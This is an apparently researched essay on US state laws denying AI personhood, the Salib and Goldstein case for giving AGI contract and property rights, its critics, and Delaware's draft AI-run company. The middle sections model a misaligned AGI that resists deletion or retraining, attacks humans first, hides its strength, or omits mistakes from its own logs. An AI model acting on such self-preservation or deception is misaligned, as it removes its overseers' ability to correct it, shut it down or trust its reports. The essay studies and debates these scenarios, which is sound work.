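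Several sponsors also gave religious reasons. Claggett appeals to *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his image. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights come from "the Creator—not algorithms". In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Someone who holds this belief has a reason to deny AI the rights that humans have as humans. It seems a weaker reason to deny AI the right to sign a contract, because the same states give that right to companies, which nobody thinks are made in God's image. Kalantry found a similar inconsistency when she asked the Idaho and Utah sponsors for their reasons. They treated being genetically human as the test of personhood, even though corporations are legal persons without being genetically human.

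The Tennessee sponsors were also worried about children, and cited teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots that encouraged self-harm. The problem is real, but redefining "person" does not change what a chatbot may say to a child or how a company may design it. The ban on AI marriage in Ohio's bill does have a practical use, because it would keep an AI from gaining the power spouses often have to make medical or financial decisions for an incapacitated partner.

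None of these aims requires a declaration that AI isn't conscious. Alexander and Simon note that the law stops people from marrying animals without asserting that animals have no feelings. Ohio could likewise adopt every prohibition it wants on marriage, management and property and leave the question of consciousness to scientists.

The Ohio declaration could also do harm. It would apply "for all purposes", so a judge or agency in the state could not act on evidence that a future system suffers, however strong that evidence was. Alexander and Simon prefer an approach like the one American states use to determine brain death, which relies on medical indicators that experts review and update. Even Hoel and Aguirre, who think present systems are unlikely to be conscious, do not rule out artificial consciousness.

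### Expiry dates and review

Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review makes the most concrete proposal for making exclusion laws easier to revise. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the bills he examined expires or provides for scientific review.

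He offers two remedies. One is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. He suggests ten years for Oklahoma. The other, which he considers the minimum, is a review trigger. The legislature would have to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states had materially changed. The ban would stay in force in the meantime.

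Rost overstates the problem when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them at any time. Without a sunset clause, though, supporters of AI personhood have to find time and votes for a repeal that few voters will care about. A sunset clause would shift that work to the ban's defenders, because the ban would lapse unless it was renewed. A renewal vote may not prompt much reflection. Congress has repeatedly renewed the most disputed powers in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of Rost's own examples, sometimes just before they were due to expire.

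Letting a law that only denies AI personhood expire would do little harm, because AI systems would still be nonpersons under ordinary law. But if the whole of a bill like Ohio's expired, the rules on who pays for harm would expire too, at a time when far more people might be relying on them. It would be better to make the liability rules permanent and put an expiry date only on the declaration about consciousness, if a legislature insists on including such a declaration.

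A review trigger takes less work and suits the personhood ban better. However, "materially changed" is vague, and the National Academies might never issue a finding, perhaps because nobody pays for the study. Rost also mentions the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises as the science develops. A committee required to report every few years would avoid having to decide when to begin a review.

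Rost fears that exclusion laws could discourage research even without banning it. He compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the use of federal disease-control money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 percent. The comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because Congress attached that condition to money the researchers depended on, while the state AI laws don't affect research budgets.

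### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project goes to court on behalf of animals such as elephants and chimpanzees. The sponsor of Utah's law had cited one of its cases, about an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a reason for his bill. In January 2025 the group and a local lawyer, Joel Ban, asked a Utah court to strike the law down. They were concerned with animals, but the law's ban on legal personhood also covers AI, so a ruling against it could have affected both.

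The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) relies on four provisions of the Utah constitution. Its main argument concerns the separation of powers. American courts develop the common law, which includes recognizing new rights and abolishing old ones. The plaintiffs agreed that the Legislature may change this law but denied that it may forbid judges even to consider whether something is a person. They also pointed to pet trusts, in which an owner leaves money for an animal's care. They argued that if an animal has a right to that money, it is a legal person for that purpose, and that Utah had abolished the means of enforcing the right.

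In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), the Utah Attorney General's Office replied that the law "merely codifies" a long-standing principle and takes away no one's existing rights. It also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had suffered no injury of their own, and that someone in a real dispute over a pet trust would be a better plaintiff. Utah courts had sometimes heard cases of great public importance from plaintiffs who had suffered no personal injury, but the Legislature had just abolished that exception, effective May 7, 2025.

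The court dismissed the case on May 8. Liebman reports that it did so on justiciability grounds, meaning it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide and did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. Rost describes the case as still pending, which could be true only if the plaintiffs appealed.

A challenge on behalf of an AI system would be harder still. The system could not sue because it isn't a person, so a human or a company would have to show a loss. A plausible plaintiff would be a business that had a contract with an AI system recognized as a person elsewhere and could not enforce the contract in Utah.

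### Later legislatures and federal law

The plaintiffs read Utah's law as binding every future legislature, and the text does list the Legislature among the bodies that "may not" grant personhood. That restriction is probably symbolic, because American legislatures generally cannot use an ordinary statute to stop their successors from passing another one. A later Utah legislature could repeal the ban, or create a limited status for AI and state that the new law prevails. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent this, and none of the four states has passed one.

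The law does bind judges, agencies and local councils. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect is on judges. That effect is small for now, because American courts have consistently refused to recognize animals as persons and often say that such a change is a matter for legislatures. Liebman thinks courts should stop deferring to legislatures on this, because he found the debates in Idaho and Utah poorly informed. For AI, though, legislatures seem better placed to decide, because a workable status for software would need a register, minimum assets and some limit on copies, which a judge could hardly set up while deciding a single case.

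Congress could create a federal legal status for AI systems despite these state laws, because valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. Idaho's courts would have to respect that status, and Utah's definition covers only rights under Utah law in any case. Federal courts also decide who counts as a person or an author under federal law. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be the author of a work under the Copyright Act, and it did not need a state law denying AI personhood to reach that result.

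The federal government could also act against the exclusion laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to separate state AI regulation, though SAN notes that it did not mention personhood. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute on its own. If Congress passed a law to the same effect, provisions that only deny personhood would probably survive, since they place no burden on developers. Ohio's duties to supervise systems and report incidents would be much more likely to be overridden.

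State laws may conflict sooner if Delaware creates the proposed type of company that AI agents could run. The four exclusion laws don't address who may run a company. Ohio's bill would ban AI managers, but American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management. A Delaware company run by an AI agent might therefore be able to do business in Ohio even if the bill passes.

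## The case for giving AGI rights to contract, own and sue

American legal scholars were discussing personhood for AI thirty years before Idaho banned it. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum tested the idea on two hypothetical cases.

In the first, an AI serves as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. Solum imagined this happening in stages. A program helps a human trustee, the human comes to rely on it for almost everything, and eventually someone setting up a trust sees no reason to pay for the human. He examined two objections. One was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it lost their money, and he answered that it might carry insurance. The other was that software lacks the judgment to deal with events nobody foresaw when writing the trust. This objection is much weaker now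 than it was in 1992 because software can do more.

In the second case, an AI claims constitutional rights, such as the Thirteenth Amendment's protection from slavery. Solum considered the objections that only humans can be persons, that an AI would lack something essential (such as a soul, consciousness or free will), and that an AI should be property because people made it. He did not think these objections could settle the question in advance. If an AI behaved like a person, and research showed that the processes behind its behavior resembled those of a human mind, he saw good reason to treat it as a person.

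The essay *Tool or Colleague?*, which opposes AI personhood, observes that arguments for AI rights usually point to the law's recognition of more and more kinds of person over time and present AI as the next. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue from human self-interest instead. They claim that people would be safer if an AGI could make contracts, own property and sue, whether or not it feels anything.

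### Why an AGI without rights would strike first

The argument concerns an AGI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not want, and that can predict how people will react to it. The AGI must also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning that it has some chance of escaping human control but could also lose. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein classify current systems as low-power. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 makes that less certain, although escaping from a test is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut the system down.

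Under present law, an AGI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has a strong reason to do so, because an AGI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. Software companies already retire inferior versions all the time. The AGI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goal if the developer deletes it or changes that goal. If it resists, the police and eventually the government will side with the developer, so the AGI has to plan for a conflict with people in general. Everyone therefore shares the risk of retaliation for a shutdown that benefits the developer.

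Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", in which each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AGI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AGI attack is anything that could stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Both sides would aim to make the effects of an attack permanent, since an opponent who recovers will strike back. In the table, the AGI's payoff comes first.

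| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AGI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AGI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AGI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It does better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

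Humans and the AGI both prefer mutual peace to mutual war, but each would gain even more by striking a peaceful opponent, and each knows that the other would too. Sincerely wanting peace is therefore not enough to secure it. They could sign a contract not to attack, but nobody could enforce it, because a successful attack would eliminate either the courts or the AGI that could sue. Threatening the AGI with punishment adds little, because it already expects deletion.

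The dilemma arises only if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a good test of a remedy but a weaker prediction of what will happen.

### Why a right not to be deleted would not be enough

One remedy is to promise the AGI that nobody will delete or reprogram it, though its owner could still make it work almost all the time. In one version of the game, this promise raises the AGI's payoff for obeying an exploitative owner to 1,500, so it prefers obedience to the 1,000 it would get from war. The owner prefers exploiting the AGI, which yields 3,500, to leaving it alone, which yields 3,000.

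The AGI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so this works only if there is more than 4,000 to share. If a surprise attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original dilemma would remain, but no division could satisfy both sides.

An AGI would also find a promise of good treatment hard to believe. Its owner gives something up with every improvement in its treatment, so the AGI can expect people to withdraw the protection when it becomes a burden. If people expect the AGI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack it while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people will give up little for a being that can suffer.

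### How small trades change the payoffs

Suppose an AGI can design a vaccine, and a laboratory has computers the AGI wants to use for its own purposes. If both keep their side of a bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If the laboratory takes the vaccine and then refuses the computing time, it gets 5 and the AGI gets nothing, and the payoffs are reversed if the AGI cheats. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if both act rationally, they won't trade.

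An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. If only one party cheats, it has to pay damages, and after the costs of the lawsuit each side is left with 2. Each party now does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other party performs, and 2 rather than 1 if the other party cheats.

The AGI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate the computing time as soon as the laboratory handed it over. Tort claims matter for a similar reason, since a business offer can easily become a threat if anyone may destroy the AGI. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The AGI would also need fair procedures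 in court, at least for disputes about contracts, property and injury. It might manage without a right to sue for negligence if it were very good at protecting itself from other people's carelessness.

A single trade is worth only 3, and a successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while the parties can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack is worth, and the gains grow with every further trade.

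Rights to contract, own and sue are also more credible than a promise not to delete the AGI. Humans who keep that promise only give something up, but those who honor a contract with the AGI get something in return, such as a vaccine, so they have a continuing reason to keep the rights in place.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This understates the problem that discounting poses for their model.

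Suppose that each trade has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might cancel the AGI's rights. The AGI can then expect about a thousand trades worth 3 each, or 3,000 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 is better however patient the AGI is. Trading is better only if the risk is below about 1 in 1,667 per trade. If each trade were worth 30, the risk could be as high as about 1 in 167. The argument therefore holds only if trades are large or frequent and both sides expect the legal system to last.

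Even then, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Suppose trade is worth 10,000 to the AGI over time, but nothing if humans strike first. The AGI should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below five in six. If trade is worth 6,000, the chance has to be below one in two. Salib and Goldstein see a second use for law here, because by passing a statute that recognizes AGI contracts, humans would signal that they expect to gain from trade and intend to continue it.

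Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable support, but all of it concerns humans, who have similar needs and cannot copy themselves. Trade also did not prevent the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein themselves cite as a possible example of a war fought to stop a rival from growing stronger.

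### Rights withheld and duties added

The proposal leaves out several rights that humans have:

- A right to improve itself could make an AGI much stronger in a short time, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack early.
- A right to reproduce would let it make copies without oversight, and the copies could soon outnumber people.
- A broad right to privacy would let it develop new abilities in secret. It would also leave each side guessing about the other's strength, which makes wars more likely.

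Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. An AGI without a vote might worry that a future government would tax away everything it earned. But foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship own property and make contracts in countries where they cannot vote. Governments seldom tax away everything these groups earn, because the governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

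Once an AGI has something to lose, the law can also give it duties. It could lose money for a minor violation and its right to enter certain markets for a serious one. The suggested duties would forbid an AGI from improving its own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Another version would forbid it from getting better at particular jobs that humans still do more efficiently. An AGI might also have to record what it used its computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

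Ordinary damages would not deter a violation that has not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would set the penalty by how much the violation helped the AGI become uncontrollable. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate how much closer an unauthorized purchase of chips, for example, had brought the AGI to overpowering humanity.

### Whether the AGI would value future trade

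The AGI has to want something that humans can go on supplying. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI will probably become more efficient than people at every task it values, but they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are can still be worthwhile. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

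An AGI could be in the lawyer's position. If it wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible and was short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. But the result depends on whether people need the scarce resource to live. They need energy but not AI chips, so an AGI that was short of energy would do better to take the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

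Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker one will earn enough to live on. AGIs could bid up the prices of land, electricity and materials beyond what people can afford.

Whether an AGI chooses to attack also depends on its goals. An AGI that wants to find prime numbers forever has a reason to protect its future income, but one that wants to finish a single project by Friday may not care about trades long after that. Salib and Goldstein assume only that the AGI responds rationally to incentives, and a rational agent with a short-term goal may still choose to attack.

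### Whether courts could enforce the bargain

Courts can handle a dispute over a vaccine because the dispute is small compared with the power of the state. An AGI that loses has a reason to pay if it wants to keep trading. Collecting the money is harder if the AGI can hide its assets or move them abroad.

Like Kalantry, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that victims may have to sue an AI system with no money, which it calls "an empty formality". It adds that AI systems do not need personhood to take part in commerce. Both points are correct, but they weaken this proposal less than they weaken others. An AGI with property would at least have something for a court to seize. The bakery's agent in the flour example can buy flour without being a person, but the bakery keeps all the benefit, so the prospect of another deal gives the agent no reason to behave.

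Courts also have to enforce an AGI's contracts against humans. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on an AGI will not want it to keep its earnings, and the four states with exclusion laws have shown how unpopular AI rights can be. An AGI that read the debates in those legislatures could reasonably doubt that courts would still enforce its contracts after the next election.

### Whether either side could win outright

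Salib and Goldstein use an example to explain why both sides can gain from a bargain when war is destructive. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so each should prefer a peaceful settlement that gives it more than 40%.

Their example is less comforting if the AGI is very likely to win. With a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% of all resources from a war and would reject any settlement that gave it less. Humans could expect only 4%, so they might accept a very small share. Peace would still be possible, but only if humans gave up at least 76% of all resources.

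Salib and Goldstein accept that a high-power AGI would have no reason to bargain. They think it would have to be extraordinarily strong, since it would need to win with almost no losses, before humans could destroy the things it wanted. To help preserve the balance of power, they suggest an off-switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. The chip system has obvious risks, such as being triggered by a false alarm.

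Private-law rights could therefore increase the danger if a moderate-power AGI traded peacefully, used the profits to become a high-power one, and then attacked when humans could no longer win. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than rights preventing a war that would otherwise have happened. Their judgment depends heavily on their model, in which a moderate-power AGI without rights almost always attacks.

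The expectation that AGI will become stronger can also undermine peace before it does. The cooperative result depends on neither side knowing when the last trade will come. If humans were confident that the AGI would stop needing them in 2035, they would expect an attack then and would want to strike in 2034. The AGI would foresee this and want to strike earlier still. The duties that limit self-improvement keep such a date from becoming predictable, so the proposal can't work by granting rights alone.

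### Hoel and Aguirre's reply

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre published the fullest case against this approach on December 2, 2026. They distinguish between granting an AI legal personhood because it deserves rights, as humans do, and granting it because those rights are useful, as with companies.

For the first route, they require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They argue that frontier systems would lack this kind of consciousness even if they had some other form of it, partly because these systems increasingly operate as swarms. If thousands of copies work on pieces of a task and then stop, it is hard to identify a lasting individual who could hold human-like rights. This argument doesn't directly answer Salib and Goldstein, who rely on the second route and would give rights to an AGI with no experiences.

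*Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) describes rights as freedom from control combined with powers to act in the world. An AI system with a few rights could use them to obtain more. People sympathize with a talking machine more easily than with a company, and the machine can argue for its own cause. If it ever gained the vote, its copies could outnumber human voters.

The danger could begin with a machine-only corporation, which an AI system runs without human managers, as the Delaware proposal would allow. Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. Hoel argues that an AI system in charge of a company would gain the use of all these rights at once, even though no legislature had decided to grant them to it.

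Salib and Goldstein could answer that they would not let an AGI copy itself freely or invest in political influence, and that foreign companies have long traded without gaining the vote. The first answer is fair, and it resolves the voting example unless the restrictions fail. The second is weaker because domestic companies are the closer comparison. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not limit those companies' independent spending on elections, a result nobody had planned when legislatures first let companies own property.

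A deeper disagreement is about what would happen if the AGI had no rights. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control of AI systems, which assumes that people can. Salib and Goldstein write about a system that humans no longer securely control, and they think that treating it as property would provoke conflict. They agree that a ban on building such systems until they can be made safe might be wise, but doubt that governments could carry it out. The forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* draws a similar contrast between research on controlling unaligned agents and giving those agents the autonomy they ask for. It considers giving them many of the rights of an adult human, including self-ownership.

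For systems that humans can still control reliably, Hoel and Aguirre have the better argument, because the rights would add little safety and might be difficult to take back. Denying rights to a moderate-power AGI would not by itself restore control. A legislature would therefore need evidence of how controllable a system was before granting it rights, but a misaligned AGI might hide its strength.

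### Rights and the off-switch

Some critics fear that AI rights would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among these critics. Alexander and Simon reply that American law already balances one person's rights against the safety of others. On this view, the law could require an off-switch even for an AI system with the fundamental rights of a natural person, provided that the switch suspended the system reversibly and preserved its weights and current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

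A state would need a separate power over the machines to switch off an AI system with only corporate-type rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats the problem as already solved for such a system, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. Dissolving a company ends its legal existence and lets creditors claim its assets, but it doesn't stop a program from running on a server.

An off-switch could also weaken the AGI's incentive to trade. In the game, shutting down the AGI counts as an attack, so an AGI that expected officials to suspend it whenever it became inconvenient would have little reason to value its contracts. Requiring officials to show a judge evidence of danger before suspending the AGI, except briefly in an emergency, would protect that incentive better than letting them suspend it at will.

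### Granting personhood in pieces

The proposal to grant only private-law rights fits the Law Commission's description of personhood as a bundle of rights and duties. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is any hidden fact about whether an AI system is "really" a person. They see personhood as a set of arrangements that people invent to solve practical problems. On this view, a legislature should ask which rights and duties would help in a given case, and need not choose between treating an AI system as a human and as a mere tool.

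Shipping law has long worked in a similar way. An unpaid fuel supplier can often sue the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it, which helps when the owner is abroad or hard to identify. This does not give the ship other rights, such as the right to vote or to sue for defamation.

A state could similarly let an AGI hold a limited sum and make contracts up to that amount, then consider extending its rights after several years. This trial would show whether courts could collect debts from it. But some of these rights are of little use without others. An AGI gains little from making contracts if it cannot keep what it earns, or from owning computers if anyone may delete it. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat contract, property and tort rights as a package.

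Granting rights gradually does not remove Hoel and Aguirre's worry either, because each grant could become the basis for demanding the next. A trial would be safer if the rights expired unless the legislature renewed them, but an AGI that could lose all its rights on a known date would have less reason to behave well as that date approached.

### Which copy holds the right

A person has one body, so it is usually clear who signed a contract. If software signs one, several things could count as the signer. A model is a set of weights, and a company may run thousands of instances of it at once, each with its own instructions and memory. The company may also replace the weights while keeping the name and the memory.

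Salib and Goldstein do not settle which of these is the AGI. They suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as one decision-maker. That is reasonable for predicting a war, but less helpful to a court deciding who owes an unpaid bill. Copies of one model might also pursue different goals if they are given different instructions.

| Who holds the rights | What a creditor could claim | Main difficulty |
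| --- | --- | --- |
| Each running instance | Only what that instance owns | An AGI could leave its debts with a copy that owns nothing |
| The model | The assets of all its copies | One copy's mistake could ruin the others, and an update might create a different person |
| A registered account with its own assets | Whatever the account holds | Someone could change the software behind the account |

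Whether the legal person is the model or each running instance also affects tort claims. If each instance is a person, closing a program could amount to destroying a person, and a company might do that millions of times a day. If the model is the person, deleting one copy does the model little harm while others survive, though the deleted copy may have had memories and unfinished contracts that no other copy shares.

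A registered account is the most workable of the three for commerce. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend registering AI systems, though they want a natural person to control each system and courts to be able to read its decisions. The register could list the account's assets, the software that acts for it and any limit on running copies. The account would have to remain liable for its debts after a change of software, as a company does after a change of managers.

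## Companies run by an AI agent

A company is already a registered legal entity with its own assets, and company law has few rules about who or what makes its decisions. As Hoel fears, an AI agent running a company could therefore use the company's rights without any vote on AI personhood.

### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law might already allow this without any human owner. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners, called members, are not usually responsible for its debts. An operating agreement sets the company's internal rules, and members can write it almost as they like. The method has four steps:

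1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, its hardware and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

The software never becomes a legal person, but it controls one.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern interpreted a model statute, which many states have copied, as letting the operating agreement override that rule. He also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member without any human owner.

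Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that courts would read these statutes as a whole and not conclude that legislators had accidentally given software most of the benefits of personhood. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern about the law and thought the result was dangerous. He expected such companies to be most successful in crime and doubted any government could stop them, because states compete for company registrations and a company can easily move.

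Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reports. That doesn't refute Bayern, since in his method a human starts the company. A more practical obstacle is that American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a business customer, so a memberless company might be unable to open an account.

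Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers making an AI a legal person once it has self-awareness, so that it could serve directly as a director, partner or member. Unlike Bayern's method, this would require both a self-aware AI and a new law.

### Who could form a Delaware AIC

Delaware is considering a type of company that would be openly run by an AI agent but still have an owner. Delaware News reports that a resolution gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law. The result, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a draft dated June 2. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected firms may do what ordinary rules forbid or leave unclear.

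Only a business entity formed under Delaware law could apply, although another part of the draft lists individuals among those who may own an AIC. An individual could easily meet this requirement by forming a Delaware LLC, which is quick and cheap.

The applicant would have to describe the risks to its customers and outsiders, explain how it would end the test, disclose past convictions and civil judgments, and swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. It would also list the state laws and licenses it wants to be exempt from. No exemption could cover criminal or consumer protection law, and a state agency could veto an exemption from any rule it enforces.

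A committee of ten voting members would decide each application, normally within 30 days, and the draft allows no appeal. The members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission and six appointees, two of them chosen by the Secretary. The Secretary would also chair the committee and, personally or through a designee, review each application and recommend an answer.

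The Chief Justice's seat could create a conflict of interest, because he or she could hear an appeal involving a company that he or she had voted to admit. Disputes over an AIC's transactions would go only to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and appeals from that court go to the state's Supreme Court.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, which provides the money and receives the profits. If the member dissolves or goes bankrupt, it loses its membership, and an AIC without a member has to wind up. Bayern's method would therefore fail under this draft. An AIC also could not be the member of another AIC.

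### What the agent could do

The agent would be the company's manager and run it "without routine human supervision". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do". He said this included filing lawsuits, but the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

The member would also choose the agent, and could change its training or dissolve the company at will. The agent could use some private-law rights but would own nothing itself. A misaligned AGI in this position would lack the stake in peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein want to give it.

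An AIC would have to stay within a published statement of purpose. Banking is the only line of business that the draft excludes. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that he did not believe a company would do that in the real world. (The plant would still need a federal license, which Delaware can't waive.)

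Read literally, the draft also prevents an AIC from selling to individuals. An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity leaves out individuals. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. Under the literal reading, an AIC could not run such a shop. The drafters may not have intended this, since the draft mentions consumer protection several times.

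Many legal wrongs depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can derive from its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This is a neat solution, because a plaintiff who accused an AIC of fraud would not have to explain how software can know or intend something. But the presumption of knowledge is broad. If developers trained the model on much of the internet, an AIC might have to show that its agent did not know about an obscure safety warning from years earlier.

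### Capital, records and disclosure

The draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. An AIC would also need enough capital for its type of business, and it could not pay profits to its member if the payment would leave it short of capital.

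The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The member would keep the business records for at least two years after the test, and officials could inspect them. The Innovation Attorney writes in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that a contract binds the AIC only if a compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. The draft requires a record, but it does not void an unrecorded contract. The commentary's better point is that the log could become evidence against the member, although an agent that writes its own log might leave out its mistakes. The public would see little of this material because, as Quinn notes, the draft exempts many records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

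Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the test will end and how to complain. It would also have to warn that Delaware does not endorse the test and that the member has a liability shield. A business that went ahead would accept the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, as the only place to sue.

In the flour example, this warning would help the mill, which could ask for payment in advance. It would not help the furniture maker, who never deals with the purchasing company and would first hear of it after the rack collapsed.

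### Suspension and expiry

The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law, exceeding the committee's approval or harming the interests of the state or its residents, or was about to do so. The participant could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, but no further. Creditors and the Attorney General could separately ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for example because it was short of capital.

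Dissolving the company would not by itself stop the software, so the applicant's ability to terminate the agent is very important. The draft calls for a sworn statement about this ability but does not require a demonstration.

Each test would have to finish within 24 months of registration. The sandbox would close 30 months after the program began, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. An AIC that registered a year into the program would therefore have only 18 months to finish its test.

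The Act could also expire too soon. If the program took the full six months allowed to begin, the Act would expire just as the sandbox closed, six months before the committee's final report was due and while some people with claims against a dissolved AIC still had up to three years to sue. The draft should keep the reporting duty and these claims in force after the Act expires.

### The case for the draft

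According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly as of November 19, 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on autonomous companies would not work. They write that agents will trade anyway, and that without legal status in the United States the business will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They argue that a registered company would give victims someone to sue, and that a pilot would give legislators evidence before they decided on permanent rules.

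John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance and leads the partnership developing the program's framework for industry. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that the plan's two advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

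Having an interest in an argument doesn't make it wrong. This one is strongest for software with no known owner, but someone running an anonymous agent offshore is unlikely to apply to a committee that asks about criminal convictions. More likely applicants are firms such as the bakery, which a victim can already find and sue. For those victims, the AIC would mainly mean claiming against a company with less money instead of against its owner.

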